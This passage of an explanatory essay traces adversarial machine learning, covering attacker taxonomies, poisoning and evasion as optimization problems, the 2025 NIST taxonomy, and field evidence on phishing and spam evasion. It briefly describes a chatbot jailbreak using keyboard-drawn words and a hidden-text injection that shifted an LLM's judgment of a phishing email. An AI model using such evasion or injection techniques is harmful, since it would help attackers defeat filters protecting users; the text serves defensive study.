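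They also added privacy as a third kind of security violation, in which the attacker uses the classifier's outputs to learn about its training data. They expanded the description of the attacker mainly by giving a fuller account of its capabilities and knowledge. They developed this account for attacks on training data, but much of it also applies to evasion.

Huang and colleagues distinguished two ways of limiting what an attacker can do. In an insertion model, the attacker can add a small number of items and control their content completely. This suits spam, since a spammer can write any message but cannot supply all of a user's mail. In an alteration model, the attacker can change any of the data, but only to a limited degree, as with Globerson and Roweis's limit of *K* deletions per item. Huang and colleagues also asked whether the attacker can change innocent items. They assumed that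 an outsider usually cannot, which excludes some of the changes that worst-case learning and the prediction games allow.

The limits on what an attacker can change depend on the application. A sender decides whether a word appears in an e-mail, but not when the message arrives or what mail servers add to it. Huang and colleagues compared SpamBayes with a detector that learns a network's normal traffic from 54 measurements, one for each link. A spammer has a huge number of features but can only include or omit each one, while a network attacker has few features but can change some of them a great deal, as long as it only adds traffic and stays within each link's capacity.

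They asked separately what the attacker knows about the learning algorithm, the features and the data. They usually assumed that the attacker knows the algorithm, following Kerckhoffs' principle, a rule from cryptography that a system should not depend on unrealistic expectations of secrecy. They also warned that an attacker who knows everything can reconstruct the classifier exactly, and that assuming this may make the analysis too pessimistic.

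They tested how much knowing about traffic helped an attacker evade the network detector. The attacker added junk traffic during training so that the detector would later miss a flood of malicious traffic. One version of the attacker knew nothing about current traffic, another could see the traffic where it entered the network, and a third knew all present and future traffic. The third is impossible in practice, but it shows the limit of what the attack could achieve. The second attacker raised its chance of escaping detection from 3.67% to 28% by increasing average traffic on the links by 10%.

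By these categories, Dalvi and colleagues' Attacker knows everything relevant about the filter, while the ACRE Attacker initially knows the features and the type of classifier but not the weights. The categories make such Attackers easy to compare, but a Learner cannot determine from them which description fits its own opponents.

### The attack as an optimization problem

Battista Biggio and colleagues turned these descriptions into instructions for an attack. The attacker's goal becomes the function to optimize, its capability becomes a set of constraints, and its knowledge determines how accurately it can calculate the function. In *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines* (2012), Biggio, Nelson and Laskov applied this approach to training data. They assumed that the attacker knows the learning algorithm and the Learner's actual training data. They called knowing the actual data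 generally unrealistic, but said that an attacker could use similar data instead and that their approach gave a worst-case analysis.

A 2013 paper by Biggio, Corona and colleagues, *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, did the same for evasion. If *g* is the classifier's score, *x* the original item and *d* a measure of distance, the attacker solves

$$\min_{x'}\ g(x')\quad\text{subject to}\quad d(x',x)\le d_{\max}$$

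Biggio, Fumera and Roli's 2014 comparison of eight linear spam filters is a simple case, in which the distance is the number of changed words.

The formula has much the same parts as minimum-cost camouflage and the MAC, but in a different arrangement:

| | Minimum-cost camouflage (2004) | MAC (2005) | Evasion attack (2013) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The attacker minimizes | the cost *W* of the changes | the cost *a* of the item | the score *g* |
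| It must ensure that | the score falls by at least the gap | the classifier labels the item negative | the distance is at most *d*_max |
| To calculate this, it needs | the weights | labels only | the score, or an estimate of it |
| If evasion is too costly | it sends the original | the model has no rule | it gets as low a score as the limit allows |

In the rearranged problem, the attacker lowers the score as far as *d*_max allows, even past the point where the message gets through. The example filter gives "Pills cheap" a score of 3.0. Suppose again that the spammer can only add words, at 0.1 per character. If *d*_max is 1.2, the 2013 attacker's best option is to add "linguistics", which lowers the score to 0.6, but the message is still blocked. At 1.3, it can also add "ok", which lowers the score to −0.1 and gets the message through. This is Dalvi and colleagues' minimum-cost disguise.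 At 1.9, it also adds "thesis" and lowers the score to −1.7.

If the MAC and the 2013 attack measure cost in the same way and the attacker finds the true optimum, the smallest *d*_max at which the attack succeeds equals the MAC. With a larger *d*_max, the 2013 attacker uses the full distance allowed to lower the score further. The extra changes are wasted if the attacker knows the filter perfectly, but useful if it is working with an estimate or expects the filter to change. For example, if the provider lowered the threshold by 1.0, it would catch the message that scores −0.1 but not the one that scores −1.7.

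The 2013 method also needs different information from the 2004 method, which required naive Bayes weights that it could add up feature by feature. According to *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the 2013 paper assumed a score that varies smoothly with the item. The attacker can then follow the slope of the score downhill, even for a support vector machine with a curved boundary or a small neural network. On a curved surface, however, this may lead to a dip that is not the lowest, so a failed attack does not prove that no better one exists.

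In the same year, Szegedy and colleagues independently used optimization to attack neural networks that classify images. As Vassilev and colleagues describe it, they minimized the straight-line distance from the original image while requiring the network to give the label the attacker wanted. This problem has the same form as the MAC, with distance in place of cost. Among later attacks on images, projected gradient descent lowers the attacker's loss within a fixed distance of the original, as in the 2013 formula. The Carlini-Wagner attack adds the distance to the attacker's loss as a penalty, as in the prediction games.

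In Dalvi and colleagues' model, the cost of a change stands for lost sales, whereas in image recognition, a small distance usually means that a person would not notice the change. That matters to an attacker only if a person will see the image. The formulas from 2013 all leave out the profit from a successful attack, so these attackers never decide that an attack isn't worth the trouble.

### The 2025 NIST taxonomy

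NIST's March 2025 edition is meant to give engineers and security specialists a common vocabulary. Vassilev and colleagues cover predictive systems, such as classifiers, separately from generative systems, such as chatbots. They classify attacks on predictive systems by the stage of learning and by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. The table compares their description with those of the Berkeley group.

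| Part of the early models | Berkeley papers, 2006–2011 | NIST, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Objective | Integrity or availability, later privacy; targeted or indiscriminate | Availability breakdown, integrity violation or privacy compromise |
| Permitted changes | Causative or exploratory; insertion or alteration | Six capabilities, including control of training data, control of test data and access to queries |
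| Knowledge | Algorithm, features and data | White-box, gray-box or black-box |
| Cost | A cost function for each side | No cost function; distance limits and other constraints in particular attacks |
| Order of play | Defender, then attacker | Training stage or deployment stage |
| Learner's reply | Retraining and a repeated game | A separate discussion of mitigations |

The attacker's goals and capabilities are almost unchanged. A causative attack is now called a training-time or poisoning attack, and an exploratory integrity attack is called an evasion attack. The other capabilities include control of the model and of its source code, which hardly came up when a mail provider trained its own filter. For generative systems, Vassilev and colleagues add a fourth goal, misuse, which means getting around restrictions on what the system will produce.

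Barreno and colleagues called an attack targeted if it was aimed at a particular item. NIST still uses the term this way for poisoning, but it calls an evasion attack targeted when the attacker chooses which wrong label the item gets. A spam filter has only two labels, so every successful evasion of it would be targeted in this second sense.

NIST's three levels of knowledge are a coarser version of Huang and colleagues' list. A white-box attacker knows the whole system, like the Attacker in Dalvi and colleagues' game. A black-box attacker knows little or nothing about the system but may be able to query it. The ACRE Attacker falls between the two, at the level NIST would call gray-box.

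Vassilev and colleagues treat optimization as a technique for building attacks. They write that researchers with full knowledge of a model commonly produce attacks by "solving an optimization problem written from the attacker's perspective". The problem includes an objective, such as a particular wrong label, and a measure of similarity to the original input. They do not claim that real attackers solve such problems. They explain that white-box analysis tests a system against worst-case adversaries, and they consider black-box attacks more practical.

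Without a cost function, the taxonomy has no general way to express how a change affects the attacker's purpose. Vassilev and colleagues deal with this case by case. An altered malicious program must still run, and altered text must keep its meaning. In one of their examples, a chatbot refuses to discuss a forbidden word but answers when the user draws the word with keyboard characters. The two prompts look completely different but mean the same thing, so a cost per changed character or word would greatly overstate the difficulty of the attack.

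The taxonomy's stages show whether an attack happens before or after training, but not which player commits to a choice first or what the other player expects. Filters from the simultaneous-move game and the Stackelberg game would both face attacks at the deployment stage, although their Learners reason differently about the attacker.

Parts of the Learner's side survive in NIST's advice on defenses. Vassilev and colleagues consider adversarial training, a form of worst-case learning, among the most promising defenses. They also want developers to test each defense with adaptive attacks, which take that defense into account, and cite work in which researchers used such attacks to get around 13 published defenses. This testing resembles a game in which the Learner moves first and the attacker sees the move. But the developer learns only how well one defense holds up, whereas Brückner and Scheffer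 tried to calculate the best filter to commit to.

### Inheritance or ordinary security practice

Huang and colleagues restate the cost-based models and describe near-optimal evasion as their own extension of Lowd and Meek's work. Blaine Nelson co-wrote the Berkeley taxonomy, the papers on near-optimal evasion, and Biggio's papers of 2012 and 2013, so at least one of the people who wrote the attack formulas of those years knew the earlier cost functions very well.

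The link to NIST is weaker. Vassilev and colleagues name Dalvi and colleagues and Lowd and Meek among the first to demonstrate evasion, but credit this work with showing that linear spam filters were vulnerable, not with the game or the cost function. They also list Kearns and Li as an early case of evasion, although that work concerned corrupted training data. For earlier ways of classifying attacks, they cite a 2018 survey by Biggio and Roli and work by Suciu and colleagues. Their reference list has no entry with Barreno or Brückner as first author.

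Most of the attacker description arguably comes from ordinary computer security. Barreno and colleagues wrote that security evaluation normally identifies classes of attack, tests the system against them and then strengthens it, and that their paper "follows exactly this model". They defined a threat model as a profile of the attacker's motivation and capabilities, a definition familiar to security engineers. Kerckhoffs' principle and the distinction between integrity and availability come from the same tradition. In 2006, Barreno and colleagues discussed Dalvi and colleagues' game and ACRE only as related work, after setting out their axes and analyzing their own optimal attack.

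The optimizing attacker could also have come from security research. Barreno and colleagues defended their assumptions about the attacker's abilities by citing that field's common practice of overestimating an attacker when in doubt. Finding the most damage an attacker can do within given limits is an optimization problem, and researchers can arrive at it without game theory. The 2013 attacks support this view to some extent, since two groups formulated such problems independently, but they don't prove it, because one of those groups included Nelson.

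The attack categories that reached NIST probably owe more to security practice than to the games, though the cost-based models do seem to have shaped the work on evasion up to 2013. The clearest evidence is that later work dropped the 2004 model's comparison between the cost of an attack and its profit, which security practice would not supply. The Berkeley papers keep a cost function but do not use it to predict when a spammer will give up. Biggio and colleagues' formula has only a limit on changes, and NIST's classification has no cost function.

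Whether real attackers optimize therefore matters more in Dalvi and colleagues' game than in a security test. In a security test, the optimal attacker sets an upper limit on the damage, which holds even if every real attacker is less skilled. Dalvi and colleagues instead use the optimal spammer to predict what real spammers will do, so the improved filter can fail if the prediction is wrong.

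## Do real attackers optimize?

The assumption that attackers optimize can be read in three ways. As a description, it means that spammers and fraudsters actually choose the best change available to them. As a worst case, it means only that a Learner should judge a defense by the most damaging attack the rules allow, whether or not anyone would carry it out. As a convenience, it lets the Learner calculate the Attacker's behavior.

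The assumption that attackers optimize can be meant as a description of real attackers, as a worst case, or as a convenience, and each calls for different evidence. Records of real attacks can support or undermine the description. They cannot refute the worst case, which fails only if the permitted changes leave out something attackers can do, or if the search misses the most damaging attack. A convenience should be judged by the filters it produces. Brückner and Scheffer's assumption of an exact best response has some support by this standard, since most of their filters did better than ordinary ones on later mail.

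The description of attackers as optimizers is hard to test because almost any behavior is optimal under some cost function. A spammer who adds three words when two would be enough may be careless, or may have saved an hour of work that the model leaves out. To test the description properly, researchers must measure the costs or fix them in advance.

### Looking for optimizers in the field

At a research seminar in July 2022, several participants from industry remarked that "real attackers guess". Many published attacks on neural networks rely on gradients to find the small changes to an item that lower its score fastest. For *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022) searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports about harm from AI, and found no incident in which an attacker had used gradients.

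Apruzzese and colleagues then obtained data from a security company whose detector uses deep learning to recognize phishing sites, which imitate a bank or another business to steal passwords. In July 2022 alone, the detector could not confidently classify some 9,000 phishing pages, so human experts had to review them. The vast majority were unlike anything in the training data. In a small subset of the rest, the researchers found tricks known for decades, such as blurring a logo.

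The sample could easily have missed skilled attackers. An attacker who stops at the easiest disguise that works would end up near the threshold, among the uncertain pages, but one who lowers the score as far as possible would have the page confidently labeled innocent, and no expert would see it. Apruzzese and colleagues acknowledged that real attackers may compute gradients even though no one can yet prove it.

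Later work has not filled this gap. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026), a paper on network intrusion detection, repeats that there is no concrete evidence of gradient-based evasion by real attackers, but it relies on earlier work for this claim. It also explains why such attacks would be difficult. Outsiders cannot see the model or freely query it, and the features of network traffic are so closely linked that an attacker can hardly change one without changing others.

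An attacker can also optimize without gradients. Lowd and Meek's attackers used only labels, and *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) considers an attacker who tries random variations of a malicious file and keeps the best.

People can do such a search by hand. CUJO AI's *MLSEC 2021 Anti-phishing Evasion Track* describes a contest in which participants altered the code of 10 phishing pages. Each page had to look the same in a browser and receive a phishing probability below 0.1 from each of seven models. The organizers broke ties by the number of queries, and a perfect entry needed at least 70. According to Apruzzese and colleagues, the winning team used 320 queries and was the last to submit a solution, while the third-place team used 608 and was the first. Both teams relied only on their knowledge of the field.

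So which team did better depends on whether a query or an hour of work costs more. Researchers rarely consider this question. Apruzzese and colleagues went through 1,549 papers from four leading security conferences between 2019 and 2021 and found 88 on attacks against machine learning or defenses against them. Only three of the 88 gave a cost in money, and none counted human effort.

Queries may also reveal less in practice than in the ACRE model. The first layers of Facebook's four-layer spam detection system are meant to stop large-scale attacks, including repeated queries. The result depends on several layers and arrives with a delay, so a spammer may not know which test message caused it.

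### What missed phishing looks like

Ji, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Effectiveness and Robustness of Visual Similarity-based Phishing Detection Models*, collected about 451,000 phishing pages from July 2021 to July 2023. They tested detectors that compare a page's logo or overall appearance with those of known brands, then examined 6,000 missed pages by hand, 1,000 for each of six detectors. The table shows the results for the four detectors that use logos, with outdated logos counted among the visible differences.

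| Detector | Visible difference | Outdated logo | Logo closely resembles the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| PhishIntention | 55.5% | 15.4% | 44.5% |
| Phishpedia | 73.6% | 19.4% | 26.4% |
| PhishZoo | 35.1% | 0.8% | 64.9% |
| Involution | 76.0% | 10.2% | 24.0% |

The visible differences included missing logos, new colors and added text. Some were probably not attempts at evasion. Phishpedia had missed many pages because its reference list of about 3,000 logos was out of date. When Ji and colleagues added about 100 images to the list, the detection rate for brands on it rose from 74.5% to 88.0%.

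The close resemblances are more suggestive. Phishpedia flags a logo if its similarity to a known one reaches 0.83. Of the 206 closely matching logos that Ji and colleagues analyzed for this detector, 190 scored between 0.6 and 0.83, which they thought could be a sign of attackers tuning their pages. But the same pattern could arise without tuning, because every missed logo scores below the threshold by definition, and one that looks genuine should still score fairly high. Phishers also probably had little reason to test their pages on research prototypes.

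In *A Closer Look At Modern Evasive Phishing Emails*, Boulila, Dacier and colleagues studied 5,181 malicious emails that employees of five companies reported between January and October 2024. All had passed commercial security products. At least 270 contained a long stretch of random text, much like the padded spam of 2004. Another 103 led to pages whose colors were all shifted very slightly, perhaps to confuse detectors that compare images. The shift was the same on every page, which suggests the attackers used a standard trick instead of calculating a separate shift for each page.

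Attackers put most of their effort into things that a word-based model of spam does not include. Of 1,267 messages that led to password-stealing pages, 943 used a commercial service that blocks automated visitors, which kept security scanners from seeing the page. Attackers also registered their domains a median of 24 days before sending the messages, apparently because filters distrust new domains. Some security firms consider a domain new for 90 days, but only 102 of the 522 domains were older than that. An attacker who knew of this limit and lost nothing by waiting would have waited longer, so 24 days could be either a mistake or a sensible compromise, depending on the drawbacks of delay.

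Boulila and colleagues' sample contains only attacks that got past the filters and that an employee then noticed. It shows that some attackers study defenses closely, but not how common such attackers are among all phishers.

### Hidden text in email

Some recent emails contain text that a filter reads but the recipient cannot see, a technique closely related to good words. In January 2025 Cisco Talos, Cisco's security research group, reported an increase in email threats that use it. Its *Too salty to handle* describes examples from March 2024 to July 2025. A fake PayPal message contained a hidden sentence about an order. Other senders put invisible characters inside brand names, which breaks up a word as "v.ia.g.ra" did but leaves it looking normal. In one English phishing email, hidden French words confused the part of Microsoft's filter that identifies the language.

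Dalvi and colleagues' model penalized the spammer for every added word, but hiding the words avoids nearly all of that penalty. The main risk for the sender is that the filter will detect the hidden text. Cisco Talos recommends detecting and removing hidden text before the rest of the filter processes the message, which doesn't require predicting which words an attacker will choose.

Legitimate senders also hide content in email, for tracking images and for layouts that adapt to phones, so hidden content doesn't prove bad intent. Cisco Talos examined about a month of email that its customers had reclassified in 2025 and found hidden content much more often in spam than in legitimate messages. The count includes harmless uses, and Cisco has a commercial interest in the finding because it sells email filters.

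Cisco Talos describes attackers who guess which features a filter uses. They may guess that it uses a large language model. In a demonstration with the small model GPT-4o mini, a short hidden addition to a phishing email changed the model's assessment of the email's intent from "neutral" to "positive". The demonstration does not show how often this would get a message past a complete filter.

Attackers' guesses can remain popular even when they do not work. In 2006 Graham-Cumming quoted the filter company Process Software as saying that common tricks against Bayesian filters had "little (if any) success" but still appeared very frequently in spam. The company had an interest in saying so because it sold such a filter, but Lowd and Meek had also found that adding random dictionary words usually made a message look more like spam. Spammers who added them were not optimizing against that kind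 of filter. The tactic may still have been sensible if they faced many filters at once, because random additions did defeat filters that compared messages with known spam.

### What a disguise costs the attacker

In *Are Adversarial Phishing Webpages a Threat in Reality?*, Yuan, Hao and colleagues (2024) measured how much a disguise harms the attacker's purpose, which researchers had to assume in their models of 2004–2011. They showed each of 470 people in the United States screenshots of 15 web pages. Each set mixed legitimate pages with phishing pages, which were ordinary for half the participants and evasive for the rest. Some of the evasive pages came from Apruzzese and colleagues' sample, and Yuan and colleagues made the others by altering pages to get past their own detector.

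| Type of phishing page | Correctly recognized |
|---|---|
| Ordinary | 51% |
| Evasive, from real attackers | 63% |
| Altered by researchers: spelling mistakes | 85% |
| Altered by researchers: visible password | 56% |
| Altered by researchers: images at the bottom | 53% |
| Altered by researchers: new background | 50% |

Ordinary pages fooled people 49% of the time and real evasive pages 37%, so the disguise lost the attacker about a quarter of the potential victims. Suppose an ordinary page gets past a detector with probability *q* and a disguised one with probability *r*. Ignoring the work involved, the disguise is worthwhile if

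$$0.37\,r>0.49\,q$$

so it has to raise the chance of getting through by about a third. Against a detector that stops 90% of ordinary pages, it is enough to get slightly more than 13% of the disguised pages through.

These numbers are rough because the two groups saw different pages and all the participants knew the study was about phishing, which probably made them more alert than usual. Even so, three of the researchers' four alterations made no statistically significant difference to recognition. Real phishers may therefore have been using more noticeable disguises than they needed, unless less noticeable ones would have failed against the company's detector.

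The results also show that the size of a change is a poor measure of how much it weakens the attack. Spelling mistakes gave a page away even though they alter very little of it. Changing the background made no measurable difference, despite altering a large part of the image.

### The objection to small changes

In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) argued that research on defending image classifiers had adopted unrealistic rules. In well over fifty papers, the attacker received a randomly chosen image and could change it only by a small measured distance. Gilmer and colleagues looked for a real system whose attackers would have to make undetectable changes and found no convincing example.

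Someone who illegally streams a boxing match can crop the picture or film it from a television screen, because viewers want to see the fight and will put up with the changes. A spammer can design an image advertisement from scratch, so it doesn't have to resemble an original. A person who wants self-driving cars to miss a stop sign can knock it over.

Gilmer and colleagues tested a handwritten-digit classifier that had the best known defense under the usual rules. When they altered the background of the images but left the digits legible, the classifier got every image wrong. They also drew randomly oriented lines across the images and found an error within six queries half the time.

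An attacker may not need to alter an item to get it past a classifier. If the classifier makes mistakes on ordinary items, the attacker can submit one after another until one gets through. Many of the defenses that Gilmer and colleagues reviewed made such mistakes more common, which made this attack easier.

They explicitly exempted some earlier work on spam, malware and network intrusion from their criticism. In Dalvi and colleagues' model, for instance, the spammer has a commercial reason to limit the changes, but Globerson and Roweis's fixed number of deletions is less closely tied to what a spammer wants.

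Ji and colleagues' experiments support the objection in the case of phishing. They combined brands' pages with imitation web addresses and altered the logos. Phishpedia detected 67.7% of the pages with unaltered logos and 58.7% of those with small calculated changes. It detected only 17.9% when the colors were different and 11.4% when the logo was missing. Some other obvious changes did less damage than the calculated ones. Rotating the logo, for example, only lowered the detection rate to 65.9%. But an attacker who can make obvious changes can choose the ones that work best.

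### Why the best attack still matters

The usual reply is that a defense is unsafe if it fails against the best attack, whatever attackers do today. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) argues that a defense has to withstand future attacks as well as existing ones. It examined nine defenses accepted that year at a leading machine-learning conference and got around seven. Those seven made the usual gradient search fail, but a different search could still find the errors.

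Gilmer and colleagues give a reason passing a fixed test means so little. An attack procedure that ignores the defender's model always produces items from the same distribution, so the defender can train on a sample of them, as a mail provider does with last month's spam. Passing the test then shows that the classifier has learned to recognize the output of one procedure, and the attacker can switch to another.

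This is a strong argument for letting the attack adapt to the defense, but it does not settle which changes the attack should be allowed to make. A classifier that withstands every small change to a stop sign still cannot recognize one that someone has knocked to the ground. A worst-case test is informative about security only if it covers the changes that real attackers can make.

It may also cover attacks that nobody would find worth carrying out. Graham-Cumming found that flooding a filter's training data with one-word spam messages could weaken the filter, but it took 341,700 of them to get 101 ordinary spam messages through. A provider could reasonably give that attack a low priority.

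Recent publications differ on how much defenders should prepare for attackers who optimize. The 2025 NIST taxonomy recommends testing defenses with attacks that take those defenses into account. Ji and colleagues concluded that phishing detectors rely too much on fixed comparisons and thresholds. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* argues that, in intrusion detection, most defenses against gradient-based attacks achieve too little for the resources they require, and that simple changes made without any knowledge of the model are a more practical threat. Giving priority to those simpler attacks is reasonable, but it does not make an untested defense safe. For example, if a system cleans or filters its input before classifying it, a test in which the attacker's calculations ignore that step can make the system look safer than it is.

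### Attackers who optimize imperfectly

Some attackers do better than guessing but lack the time and skill to optimize perfectly. Apruzzese and colleagues argue that a defense that stops only attackers with limited knowledge is still valuable, because such attackers are more common. To judge such a defense, a Learner has to know how skill is distributed among its opponents and what their time is worth, but the optimizing model includes neither.

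However, the average attacker's skill may be a poor guide, because attackers share tools. Boulila and colleagues cite a study of 20,871 phishing kits, which are ready-made packages for setting up fake sites. In that study, 90% of the kits shared at least 90% of their code with other kits. One skilled programmer can therefore improve the attacks of many people who could not have designed those attacks themselves.

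Economists often describe imperfect choice with a quantal response model, in which people choose better options more often but not always. If several disguises would all get a message through and disguise *i* costs *c*ᵢ, the probability that a spammer picks it is

$$P(i)=\frac{e^{-\lambda c_i}}{\sum_j e^{-\lambda c_j}}$$

λ measures how strongly cost affects the spammer's choice of disguise. At λ = 0 every disguise is equally likely, and when λ is large the spammer almost always picks the one with the lowest cost.

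The four disguises of "pills cheap" in the earlier example cost 1.3, 1.5, 1.7 and 1.9. At λ = 5, a spammer choosing among them would use the lowest-cost one 64% of the time and the others 24%, 9% and 3% of the time. A Learner who expected only the lowest-cost disguise would be wrong more than a third of the time.

This more realistic model requires the Learner to estimate λ as well as the costs, and to know which disguises the spammer considered. From observed choices, the Learner can infer only the product of λ and the differences in cost, so it may be unable to distinguish a careful spammer for whom changes cost little from a careless one for whom they cost a lot.

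Adversarial risk analysis instead represents the Attacker's costs with probability distributions. The Learner has to specify these distributions, and experiments like those by Yuan and colleagues could provide some of the information needed. Data from the filter itself may be less useful, since Brückner and colleagues found that even recent mail provided almost no information about the right penalty for changing a message.

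Ian Goodfellow, who co-wrote the 2018 paper with Gilmer, proposed in it that defenders estimate how often they face an attack. Goodfellow considered it too optimistic to assume that an attacker is never present and too pessimistic to assume that one always is. Suppose a defense lowers accuracy on ordinary items by *a* and raises it on attacked items by *b*. If a fraction *p* of items come from attackers, the defense is worthwhile when

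$$p\,b>(1-p)\,a$$

In one comparison of image classifiers, a defended model was better than an undefended one only if attackers were present at least 7.1% of the time, so its gain under attack was about 13 times its loss on ordinary images.

This calculation doesn't require the attacker's costs, but the Learner has to know *p* and the kind of attack it will face. It can estimate *p* by counting attacks on its current system. That estimate may be too low for a new system without the defense, because attackers who gave up on the current system may return when evasion becomes easier.
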